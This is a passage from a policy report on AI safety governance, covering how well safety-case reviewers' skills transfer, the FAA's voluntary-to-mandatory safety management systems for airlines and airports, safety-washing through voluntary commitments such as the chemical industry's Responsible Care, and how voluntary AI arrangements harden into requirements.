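A reviewer's skill is transferable if it still works on unfamiliar cases, which might involve a different developer, a different kind of risk, or an argument on which a binding decision depends. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals are often expert in only part of their work. Their example was financial analysts, who may be good at judging whether a firm will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced.

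METR assessed four companies in early 2026, and it sent two of its staff to investigate OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists none of the three people who wrote the October review of Anthropic among its contributors. METR can evidently work with more than one company as an organisation, but this is weaker evidence that any one person's skill carries over from one company to another.

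The limits of a reviewer's skill are clearer when the risk changes. METR said it lacked the expertise to investigate whether automation of AI research would give early warning of similar dangers in biology or cybersecurity, and it did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons were not running on contractors' conversations for part of the time METR was reviewing the rest of that report. A reviewer of the biological sections might also have missed this, because catching it would have required asking whether the filters were switched on everywhere. But reviewers who know how biological safeguards fail would be more likely to ask that than experts on sabotage.

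METR's reviews offer almost no evidence about binding decisions. A fairly cheap experiment could provide some by using planted flaws, as the study of software design reviews did. It would compare ten people who have reviewed AI safety arguments for at least a year with ten who have similar technical training but have not. Each person would receive ten arguments with one planted flaw apiece, mixed with several sound ones. The arguments should concern developers and risks that the experienced group has never reviewed. Some flaws could be statistical, like the one in the 80-person trial, and others could resemble the faults METR found in Anthropic's survey.

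Suppose experienced reviewers catch 60% of the flaws and the others catch 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment needs about 97 judgements from each group. Ten people per group, each reviewing ten flaws, would supply 100. In practice the experiment would need somewhat more, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. The organisers would also have to count how often reviewers object to sound arguments.

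The same experiment could address the dispute about consequences. The organisers would tell a random half of each group that they were giving advice. They would tell the other half that their verdict decided whether the imaginary model could be released, and that someone representing the developer would challenge it before a panel. People do prepare differently when they expect someone to argue back, although an imaginary licence is a poor substitute for a real one. If each person spent a week on it, the experiment would take about five person-months, a little more than the DeepMind review. If those who expected a challenge caught more flaws without rejecting more of the sound arguments, supporters of binding review would have evidence for their claim. If they only wrote longer and more cautious reports, a government might do better to keep its first reviews advisory.

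## Voluntary safety management in US aviation before it was required

From 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the US, invited airlines to try safety management systems (SMSs). An SMS is an organisation's formal process for finding hazards, controlling risks and checking that the controls work. Nearly all the airlines tried one, and in 2015 the FAA made SMSs compulsory for them. AI has no comparable record of a voluntary programme becoming mandatory.

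### An SMS and a safety case

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in June 2014. Its report, *Aviation Safety* (2014), divides a safety management system into four components. Safety policy covers management's commitments and who is accountable for them. Safety risk management means finding hazards, judging how serious they are and deciding what to do about them. Safety assurance means checking that the remedies work and looking for new hazards. Safety promotion is training and communication.

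The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) gives the example of pilots who find that landings at one airport have become harder. Each pilot might say nothing if their airline has no SMS. At an airline with one, the pilots report the problem, managers notice that several reports concern the same airport, and the airline assesses the hazard and warns the airport.

A safety case is an argument that one system is safe enough, whereas an SMS covers how an organisation works and never reaches a final conclusion. The FAA draws a similar distinction for engine makers. To certify an engine, a company must show that the probability of dangerous failures is below a specified limit. Under the SMS rules, it must also consider whether a change in its design process could lead it to produce an unsafe engine. In the worked example, the developer would cite the 80-person trial in its safety case as evidence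 about the model. An SMS would cover how the developer chose 40 people per group, who approved that number, and how a worried statistician could have objected.

This limits what aviation can tell us about reviewing safety cases. Inspectors check whether a company actually uses its process for managing risk, and they can do much of that without judging an argument about a particular aircraft. A closer parallel is SB 53's requirement that large AI developers follow their own published frameworks. Feakins and colleagues would probably find the SMS more useful to copy than the safety case, since they complain that AI researchers borrowed the safety case without the engineering process behind it.

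### The airline pilot project

The FAA set up its pilot project so that airlines could work out how to build an SMS and FAA staff could work out how to oversee one. The project was also meant to give both sides experience, according to the FAA's final rule for airlines, *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015).

Airlines progressed through four levels. At level one, top managers committed the necessary resources, compared the airline's existing practices with the SMS framework and planned how to fill the gaps. At level two, the airline had basic processes for analysing risks and tracking corrections. At level three, it had a functioning SMS, which it applied to new procedures and planned changes before anything went wrong. At level four, it had verified that the processes worked and kept improving them.

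The FAA also offered airlines free software for planning an SMS and managing the data, and 55 of them used it in the project. With an airline's permission, FAA staff could use the software to read and comment on its draft plans, which a regulator that receives only final submissions would not see.

By January 2012, 72 of about 90 airlines had joined the voluntary programme, and 17 had completed plans that the FAA had validated. Completing a plan and getting it approved took about a year on average. In 2014, GAO reported that 77 of 83 airlines were implementing an SMS, but 58 of them were still at level one or two. Only 19 airlines, fewer than a quarter of the 83, had reached the levels at which the FAA considered an SMS to be functioning.

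### Paying airports to practise

Airports began their own pilot studies in 2008. Twenty-two airports took part in the first study and nine, mostly smaller, in the second. Three from the first study later tried out the safety management systems (SMS) they had designed. The federal government paid for most of this work, and 21 of the first 22 airports received grants to develop an SMS plan.

Each airport compared its current practices with a safety management system (SMS), then wrote a manual and an implementation plan. An FAA team interviewed the participants in 2011. FAA's *Airport Safety Management Systems (SMS) Pilot Studies* (2011) reports that participants found the comparison useful because it showed that much of what they already did, such as daily inspections, could form part of an SMS. They reported better communication and more awareness of safety, and found the extra work manageable.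 But they worried about the cost and wanted templates, worked examples and clearer guidance. South Bend's airport had hired an experienced consultant but still struggled to persuade people who thought an SMS duplicated existing rules.

These reports call for some caution because the airports were talking to the agency that had funded most of them and was writing a rule that would bind them. They had reasons both to praise the programme and to complain about costs. Researchers for ACRP, a research programme for US airports, interviewed 26 of the 31 participants separately and heard about similar benefits. Eighteen airports had begun implementing an SMS, though none had finished, and many thought the studies had given them a head start on the coming rule.

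The pilot studies also helped people who had not taken part. When the FAA proposed an SMS rule for airports in October 2010, one commenter objected that the industry could hardly judge the proposal without knowing how the studies had gone. The FAA extended the comment period and published its findings. It also posted manuals, plans and comparisons that many of the participating airports had agreed to share, so officials and airport managers outside the studies could read them.

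### Whether the inspectors were ready

GAO interviewed 20 companies and airports that had taken part in pilot projects: five airlines, five airports, five repair stations, and five firms that design or make aircraft and parts. Nine doubted that FAA inspectors had enough training to oversee an SMS. Six feared that inspectors would interpret the rules differently, and 17 described uncertainty about the FAA's oversight plans as a challenge. GAO did not choose the 20 at random, so these numbers are weak evidence about the whole industry. They are still a poor result for a programme that was also meant to prepare the regulator, especially since 14 of the 20 were pleased with how the FAA had communicated and worked with them.

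By November 2013, over 2,700 of about 3,900 FAA inspectors in the relevant service had completed an initial SMS course. But the FAA had not written guidance on how to oversee the airlines' systems, and officials told GAO that they would finish the rule before dealing with oversight. GAO warned that inspectors could face a rush of requests as soon as the rule appeared, because many airlines already had an SMS and would want it checked.

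Repair stations, which maintain aircraft, had a worse experience. Of the five that GAO interviewed, four had abandoned their SMS or never really started one. One said the FAA had not answered its questions about policy changes or commented on its comparison of existing practices with an SMS. The station's staff therefore never learned whether they had done that work well, and FAA staff missed a chance to practice giving feedback.

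The FAA partly made up for its late start. On 8 January 2015, the day it published the airline rule, it also issued instructions to inspectors, *Safety Management Systems (SMS)* (2015). These explained what an airline's plan should contain and offered inspectors help from a specialist team. They also warned about plans that left every component to be evaluated in the last month before the deadline, because inspectors could not handle them all at once.

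The FAA argued in the rule that approvals should go smoothly because many of its field offices had already seen airlines' plans during the pilot. All the airlines met the final deadline of March 2018, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023). This is the best evidence that the voluntary period left both sides reasonably well prepared, but it is limited because the FAA itself decided which systems were acceptable. Its inspectors could also have approved every airline on time if they couldn't tell a working SMS from a well-written manual.

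### What the FAA used in the 2015 rule

The rule, known as Part 5, gave airlines six months to submit a plan and three years to put an SMS in place. The FAA based this timetable partly on the pilot project. Participants' plans typically showed that three years was enough, and no participant had asked for longer. Volunteers may have found the work easier than reluctant airlines would, but the whole industry met the deadline.

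The pilot also helped the FAA adapt the rule to small companies. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that represents small firms, thought an SMS would cost them too much. The FAA responded with examples based on what participants had done. Large airlines had committees of senior managers supported by working groups, while a small airline could manage with one director of safety, occasional meetings and a spreadsheet. The FAA also added a sentence requiring each SMS to suit the size, scope and complexity of the airline. It could have written that sentence without the pilot, but it would have had fewer examples of what the sentence meant.

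Several airlines and trade groups wanted the FAA to exempt participants from the new requirements or give them formal credit for their progress. The FAA refused because its voluntary guidance differed in places from the final rule, Part 5. For example, the guidance referred to "top management", but Part 5 required one named executive to be accountable for safety. The guidance also called for a company policy that encouraged employees to report hazards, while Part 5 required the policy to define requirements for reporting them. Participants whose plans the FAA had already validated could submit a shorter analysis covering only the differences, and the FAA gave them a table listing the changes. They had to redo some work, but much less than an airline starting from nothing.

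Data protection was harder to settle. Sixteen of the 20 organisations GAO interviewed were worried about sharing or protecting safety data. An airport representative gave the example of a hole in the pavement. Federal rules allow holes up to three inches deep, so an airport might record a shallower one and postpone the repair. If the hole then contributed to a small aircraft's accident, the record could become evidence against the airport, whereas an airport that had never looked for such holes would have no record to disclose.

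Congress had dealt with part of this problem in 2012 by limiting public access to information that companies voluntarily give the FAA while developing an SMS. In the 2015 rule, the FAA explained that the law did not cover records required by other regulations, bind other agencies that received the information, or necessarily keep it out of a lawsuit. An AI developer that kept a careful record of every worrying test result would have similar reasons to be concerned about who might later read it.

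The pilot did not establish whether an SMS was worth its cost. The FAA estimated that the rule would cost airlines $224 million over ten years, with benefits between $205 million and $472 million. The cost estimate excluded airlines' spending on fixing the hazards they found. Nine years later, the FAA still described the evidence from its voluntary programmes as anecdotal but encouraging. One participant, for instance, had seen a substantial drop in the main categories of risk it tracked.

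### Volunteers who knew a rule was coming

In August 2010, Congress ordered the FAA to require a safety management system (SMS) at every airline and gave it two years to issue the rule. The FAA missed that deadline by more than two years, but airlines that volunteered in the meantime were preparing for a requirement they would eventually have to meet. Even the earliest volunteers had good reason to expect a rule. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization had adopted an SMS standard for airlines in 2006 and wanted member states to make SMSs mandatory by 2009.

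Other parts of the industry had less certain prospects, and far fewer of their members were implementing an SMS. The table uses GAO's figures from spring 2014.

| Sector | Prospect of a rule | Implementing an SMS |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Ordered by Congress, final text expected within months | 77 of 83 |
| Airports | Proposed by the FAA in 2010, then delayed | 9 of 545 |
| Repair stations | FAA undecided | 15 of more than 4,700 |
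| Design and manufacturing firms | Under study by a committee | About 6 of the 11 in the pilot; about 3,000 in the sector |

Company size, as well as the expected mandate, could explain some of the difference in volunteering between airlines and repair stations, because a large company can more easily spare people to build an SMS. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because many airlines were small. In January 2012, a third of them had ten or fewer aircraft. If that was still true in 2014, about 28 of the 83 airlines were this small, and at least 22 of those must have been implementing an SMS, because only six airlines weren't. A ten-aircraft airline is still a bigger business than many repair stations, so size may have had some effect.

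Airlines also had commercial reasons to take part, since those flying abroad could face problems in countries that enforced the international standard. The FAA gave airlines more continuous attention than it gave airports and manufacturers. Its pilot projects for those two groups ran for fixed periods, while its airline project continued until the rule was nearly ready.

Most airports did not adopt an SMS, even though they had a proposed rule and federal money. The proposal itself caused some of the delay. ACRP found that airports were putting off hiring, partly because they were waiting for the FAA's final requirements. Two of the organisations that GAO interviewed did not want to continue until they knew what the rule would require, since they might have to redo the work. Companies have a reason to practise for a mandate if they expect it soon and can predict its content, but waiting can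 be sensible if the date keeps slipping and the requirements may change.

The expected mandate also makes it hard to measure what airlines learned from volunteering. By 2014 only six airlines had not taken part, too few for a good comparison of their SMSs with those of the participants. It would be better to compare airlines at different levels. If the nine airlines at level four later had fewer faults in their SMSs than the 58 at levels one and two, that would suggest that more practice had helped, although the better-run airlines may simply have progressed faster.

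### Charter operators and the 2027 deadline

In August 2014 the FAA replaced the pilot project with a continuing voluntary programme. Once Part 5 covered the airlines, the programme was mainly for companies that the rule left out. Their reasons to join included lower insurance premiums, demands from clients and easier access to foreign markets. The Federal Register notice listed 210 participants in September 2022, including 126 charter and commuter operators and 73 repair stations. The FAA's 2024 rule listed 72 in October 2023, including 45 charter and commuter operators. The two counts are hard to reconcile, and the FAA may have changed whom it counted. The 2024 rule covers about 1,848 charter and commuter operators, so roughly 7% were taking part by the higher count and 2% by the lower one. By October 2023 the FAA had proposed to make SMSs mandatory for these operators.

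Enrolment probably understates how many operators had an SMS of some kind. NBAA (2025), a business aviation association, reported a confidential survey in which 92% of respondents said they had one. But operators that answer a trade association's survey may be unusually well organised, and some may use the term loosely. The new rule was also more than a year old by the time of the survey.

That rule, published in April 2024, extended Part 5 to charter and commuter operators, air tours and certain manufacturers. Congress had ordered the FAA in 2020 to cover the manufacturers, and the FAA added the operators on its own authority. It gave existing operators until 28 May 2027 to comply, a year longer than it had first proposed. As in 2015, a company with a voluntary SMS still had to meet every requirement.

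Seventeen years after its first pilot project, the FAA had learned some things from its volunteers but could have made better use of their experience. It used their costs to estimate what the new rule would cost everyone else, though it asked only a small sample. Commenters still raised almost the same objections that GAO had heard a decade earlier: too few inspectors, too little training and inconsistent interpretations. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted more specific advice for small operators and suggested that the FAA compile examples from its voluntary programme.

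The new rule covered more than 2,500 operators, about 28 times the number of airlines in 2012. About 715 of these operators ran air tours. The FAA could not easily spend a year helping each operator with a plan, so it asked them to declare that they comply, without requiring the FAA to accept their SMS first. According to Business Aviation Insider's *Operators Share Updates on Expanded SMS Mandate* (2026), oversight starts with the declaration, and inspectors will check whether the company does what its manual says.

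In May 2026, Vertical Aviation International (VAI), a helicopter trade association, used a one-question survey, *Anonymous survey* (2026), to ask operators how far they had got towards compliance. *VAI survey* (Hill, 2026) reported that just under half of the 77 respondents said they already complied, while about a quarter had only just begun or had not started. Sampling error alone means the true share in that last group could be anywhere between about 15% and 35%. A larger problem is that operators that had done nothing may have been less willing to answer, even anonymously.

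In August, Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026) reported that most operators had not yet said they would meet the mandate. Some may be ready but see no advantage in inviting inspectors early. Others may have little time left. A consultant quoted by Business Aviation Insider thought a company new to SMSs would need six to 12 months to set one up. Marcela White, co-owner of a Houston charter company with a 16-year-old SMS, thought it took years to change a company's culture and see the benefits. If White is right, an operator that starts in late 2026 could comply on time but still have most of its learning to do.

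### Airlines and AI developers

Frontier AI developers resemble the airlines more than the charter operators in that there are few of them. A government agency could therefore comment on every developer's draft safety argument, as the FAA did with airlines' plans. If the developers agreed, as the airports did with their manuals, the agency could also publish examples of good and bad arguments.

But the airlines started with a much clearer idea of what to practise than AI developers have. They had an international framework and detailed FAA guidance, and the final rule differed from that guidance only in limited ways. Methods for AI safety cases are still unsettled, so a developer that practises now may have to redo more of its work. Airlines and regulators could also learn from a long record of accidents. The FAA identified 123 airline accidents over ten years with causes that an SMS might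 have addressed, while reviewers of catastrophic AI risk have no such list.

The aviation record therefore gives little support for replacing a mandate with a voluntary programme, since few companies enrolled when they did not expect a rule soon. It better supports having a voluntary period before a mandate, provided that the government commits to a date and publishes draft requirements. AI developers in the US are somewhere between these situations, because states are adding requirements but no federal rule sets a date when developers will have to defend a safety case. A company can still volunteer without a firm deadline, as Anthropic has done with its risk reports.

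The FAA's experience also suggests training reviewers while the programme is still voluntary rather than after the rule is finished. An AI agency could test whether its reviewers catch planted flaws when the programme begins and again a year later. It could also record whether each developer joined before or after the government announced a mandate.

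## Whether voluntary tests and documents lend companies undeserved credibility

A charter operator could use a voluntary safety management system to attract clients or lower its insurance premiums even if the system didn't work well. An AI developer can gain in the same way by announcing that a government institute or outside evaluator has tested its model.

People on both sides of the debate over mandates worry that tests and safety documents can give companies undeserved credibility. Critics of early mandates fear that if a regulator accepts a weak safety case, the public will take it for official approval. Critics of voluntary schemes reply that a company has more ways to mislead people when it picks the tests and the reviewer and decides what to publish.

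### How a developer gains credit it has not earned

Taking part in a scheme can improve a company's reputation, so a company with a bad record might be keener to volunteer than one with sound arguments. The earlier example of ten developers assumed the reverse. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, warn that an industry programme can become a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike.

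A company can also publish selectively. Suppose the model in the worked example really raises novices' success rate from 10% to 25%. A trial with 40 people per group has a slightly better than even chance of finding no significant effect. If the developer commissions three such trials from different evaluators, the chance that at least one finds no significant effect is over 90%. Even if all three evaluators do honest work, the developer can publish that trial and withhold the others.

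Even a company that publishes everything can describe a narrow test in broad terms. The statement "Independent experts tested the model before release" is true whether the experts spent two days on hacking puzzles or three months trying to defeat every safeguard. OpenAI's system card for o1 mentioned the government tests but left out their results. It did not present the tests as proof of safety, but a reader might well have found the mention reassuring.

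A company can set up a safety procedure that has no influence on its decisions. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because other people expect them to, and then keep them separate from daily work. A developer would be doing this if its safety committee received the trial report after the chief executive had fixed the launch date. Lauren Edelman found something similar among American employers. Civil rights laws were binding but vague, so employers created equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and judges came to treat these as signs of fair treatment. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditors drift towards checking an organisation's system of controls, which is easier to inspect than the work itself.

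The employers Edelman studied and the people who produced the Nimrod's safety case were all responding to a legal duty. A mandate therefore doesn't prevent empty procedures. It can require companies to take part and, if legislators write it well, dictate what they publish.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Economists have studied Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemical industry, closely enough to compare its members' reputation with their conduct. The share of the US public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, a decade that included the accident at Bhopal in India that killed thousands. The industry's main trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A member of the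 association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress every year without any outside check, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They could do this because federal law required plants to report their toxic releases, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and calculated whether each plant released more than others of its size and type.

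Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved no faster than other companies, and in some of the analyses they improved more slowly. The finding of slower improvement is uncertain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their releases more carefully. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction while improving more slowly than companies outside the programme.

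Later findings are more mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants and used a method meant to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, although a second method put the figure at only 0.66.

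Both results could be right, because an accident injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. A customer who took membership to mean that a company was generally responsible would have been right about accidents and wrong about pollution. An AI developer might likewise work hard to stop jailbreaks, which embarrass it in public, and neglect the risk of sabotage by models that only its staff use. Its reputation for preventing jailbreaks would probably lead people to assume that it manages the sabotage risk well too.

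Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) carried a reply from Yosie, a defender of Responsible Care. He cited a modernised management system and a new security programme with outside verification, which were relevant. He also noted that a world summit on sustainable development had formally recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives. That recognition doesn't rebut a finding about emissions, but it probably impressed people who hadn't read the study.

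The programme made outside certification compulsory from 2005, and this seems to have achieved less than its supporters hoped. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. As with the 80-person trial, these findings don't rule out a modest effect, but they should discourage anyone who expects AI auditors to end safety-washing. Johnston points out, in a working paper on how companies report their environmental and safety performance, that if companies tend to hide bad news, hiring a private certifier only raises the question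 of why anyone should believe the certifier.

### When companies keep voluntary promises

Some companies keep their voluntary commitments. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. A facility was more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate itself if regulators were watching it and its competitors closely, or if it had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

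This suggests that voluntary testing can work fairly well for developers that already take safety seriously, provided that a government is watching them, but is unlikely to reform careless ones. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Customers can do some of the monitoring of companies. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) found that Chinese companies certified to the same kind of international standard chose how far to comply with it, depending partly on how closely customers monitored them and what they expected customers to do about violations. A bank buying an AI model could ask for the group sizes in a safety trial before signing a contract, but few individual chatbot users could do the same.

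King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants inspect one another. The institute has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Plant managers therefore had good reason to take an unfavourable private review seriously. An AI evaluator with no legal power could have similar influence if its agreement with a developer let it report serious findings to an agency that could delay a release.

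### What AI companies did after making promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. It called them "a critical step toward developing responsible AI" when it announced them, so the companies received credit before showing that they had done anything. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024.

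The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

These scores show that companies received two years of public credit for promises that, in many cases, outsiders could not check. Companies may not have broken half their promises, though, because only one of the eight commitments included public reporting and a company could have kept the others without disclosing it. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, and some signatories hardly develop models at all.

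At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies for their most capable models, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 of the 20 had done so by December 2025. All 12 policies explained how the company might update them, but only eight companies set conditions for halting a model's development. The Future of Life Institute later criticised four companies, all among those eight, for retreating from such pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quoted its reviewers' complaint that the companies were "moving the goalposts".

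A company that openly withdraws a promise it no longer expects to keep behaves better than one that leaves the promise on its website. But it still benefited from the promise while it stood, including when legislators were deciding whether a law was necessary.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that signing a voluntary commitment reveals little about a company's safety practices. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven of the nine had signed the Seoul commitments, and their overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI and Mistral. Two signatories, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, still had no published safety policy. Mistral came last, although it had also signed the EU's code of practice. The two non-signatories, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, received a D- and an F. The institute campaigns for stronger controls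 on AI, and the panel chose how to weight the evidence. Another panel might have graded more generously, but it is less likely to have graded all the signatories alike.

Companies have also become less open by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from new questions and a different set of companies, and six of the 13 had not prepared their own reports for the index. But some companies stopped disclosing information they had shared before. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training. It did not do so in 2025, though it remained one of the most open companies.

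According to the same index, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions can get an excellent score, and without that disclosure readers cannot tell how much to discount it.

### Whether public criticism corrects the record

Defenders of voluntary documents can reply that outsiders can criticize what companies publish. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with its safety report within weeks, bloggers have criticized Anthropic's risk reports in detail, and METR has published its disagreements with Anthropic. Nobody outside government can do this with confidential filings, such as the quarterly summaries developers send to California. A weak argument may therefore protect a company's reputation better if only officials see it than if the company has to defend it in public.

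This is a good argument for publishing documents, but not for voluntary schemes in particular, since a legislature can require publication and a company can keep a voluntary document to itself.

Criticism also has to change what companies do. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. But the programme was 15 years old by the time it required outside certification, and the later studies found no clear effect from that requirement. AI companies have sometimes responded much faster. When developers were asked in 2024 to submit reports for the transparency index, the companies scored released new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 questions, and every company from the first edition published something new. The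 following year's scores suggest that such gains may not last without continued pressure.

Wan and colleagues noticed that the five Frontier Model Forum members in their index all scored in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one. If so, public ratings may get companies to disclose a minimum amount of information, but not much more.

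Critics have been sparing with their approval. The top company in the Future of Life Institute's index got a C+, and Axios reported the grade along with the ranking. But a company could still advertise that it came first, and customers and legislators might not learn about the C+ unless someone else told them.

### Safeguards against safety-washing

Each of the measures below would deal with a different way of gaining undeserved credit. The last is a recommendation by Wang and colleagues.

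| Safeguard | What it would make harder | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Testers publish the limits of each test | Passing off a narrow test as a general verdict | Quote the result without the limits |
| Testing agreements bar claims of endorsement | Advertising a test as government approval | Mention the test and let readers infer approval |
| Testers register each test before it starts | Publishing one good result out of several | Ask for an easy test |
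| A public body assigns the reviewer | Avoiding strict reviewers | Stay out of the scheme |
| Companies report on their actions six months after a pledge | Taking credit for a promise and then ignoring it | Describe its actions in flattering terms |

Stating a test's limits takes little effort, and the US and UK institutes did so for o1. But the statement usually stays in the testers' report, while the company's announcement reaches more people. A ban on endorsement claims would help if it also covered the announcement, but it shouldn't stop companies from mentioning tests altogether, since customers benefit from hearing that testers found a flaw and the company fixed it. An agreement could let a company mention a test only if it links to the testers' own summary, and could give the testers the right to publicly correct what the company says.

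Registration would do the most to reduce selective publication. If a developer commissioned three trials and published only one, readers of its announcement could find the other two in the register and ask about them. To protect secrets, the register could list only the subject and size of each trial until the model is released.

Wang and colleagues also want future commitments to specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and to be tailored to the kind of company that signs. A commitment to "protect model weights" would become a list of measures that an outsider could confirm, and it would apply only to companies that have weights to protect.

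None of this would show whether companies in a voluntary scheme cause less harm than other companies. King and Lenox could study that question because every large plant had to report its toxic releases, and they doubted that anyone could do a similar study in most other industries. AI has no equivalent. California's incident reports come closest, but the state's annual summary will leave out companies' names, so researchers couldn't use it to compare participants with non-participants. A voluntary testing programme would be much easier to judge if a law required every developer to publicly report incidents under its own name, using a common definition.

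### Measuring undeserved trust

A survey experiment could show how much credibility a test gives a company and whether the company has to do well on the test to gain it. Researchers would show people an announcement of a new model. One group would read nothing about testing, and a second would read that a government institute had tested the model. A third would read the same sentence plus a statement of the test's limits, and a fourth would read that the testers had found serious flaws. Everyone would then say whether the developer needed stricter rules. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support for stricter rules from 50% to 45%, the researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or 6,240 in total. That is far more people than the Hong trial had, but each would take part for a few minutes instead of eight weeks.

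If support for stricter rules fell by as much in the fourth group as in the second, people would be giving the company credit for being tested, whatever the testers found. If it fell in the second group but not in the third, a simple statement of limits would be worth insisting on.

Researchers should study decisions as well as attitudes, because what people do matters more. They could examine whether legislators cite voluntary tests as a reason to drop a requirement from a bill, and whether large customers ask fewer questions about models that a government has tested. They would need to compare these effects with what reviewers learned, which they could measure by planting flaws and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose that after two years of a testing programme, reviewers caught no more flaws than at the start, and legislators had dropped an audit requirement because of tests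 whose results they had never seen. The programme would then have improved the companies' reputations more than anyone's ability to judge them. If reviewers had instead gone from catching 40% of the flaws to 60%, and legislators had used their findings to write a better requirement, some undeserved credit for the companies might be acceptable.

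## Whether voluntary arrangements harden into fixed requirements

One advantage of the alternatives to mandatory safety cases is that a developer can drop a bad format without waiting for legislators to amend a statute. That advantage lasts only while the arrangement is optional, and legislators who base a law on a voluntary programme can copy its mistakes along with its lessons. During 2026, several American arrangements became less optional.

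### How a voluntary practice becomes fixed

A voluntary practice can become a condition of doing business. No general law requires software companies to have a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant checks their security controls, but many corporate customers won't buy from a company without one. The same may happen with AI audits. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have announced a package that combines SOC 2 with quarterly technical tests, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. If banks and hospitals start asking for that package, a developer with a better way of testing its agents may have to pay for the package as well as its own tests.

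A company's own format can also become the legal standard. California already accepts system cards as transparency reports. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would build on the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and stop states from regulating the same risks. Khan analysed this proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan thinks Congress could enact the transparency requirements soonest, because the companies' published reports, California's SB 53 and the EU's code already show what to include. However, SB 53 doesn't require developers to give the size of a trial, and if Congress acts in a hurry, the federal law could have the same gap. Khan wants Congress to specify what each report must contain and to give a regulator the unredacted version.

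New York and Illinois have already copied California's definition of a reportable incident, which a California official thought did not cover the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's proposal would build on all three laws. The definition was never voluntary, so doubtful provisions can also become entrenched when they start as mandates.

One evaluator's methods can also become the default. An auditor who has never reviewed an AI company would sensibly start with METR's published reviews, and might also copy the terms METR accepted at Anthropic, including Anthropic's right to redact non-public information. METR agreed to those terms for a single assessment, but another company's lawyers could present them as normal practice.

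A government can entrench evaluation methods more firmly than METR can. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods together with the companies it evaluates. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but warns that their preferences could then be mistaken for the government's judgement. Khan therefore proposes that CAISI publish the methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over their content.

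### The June order and the withdrawn models

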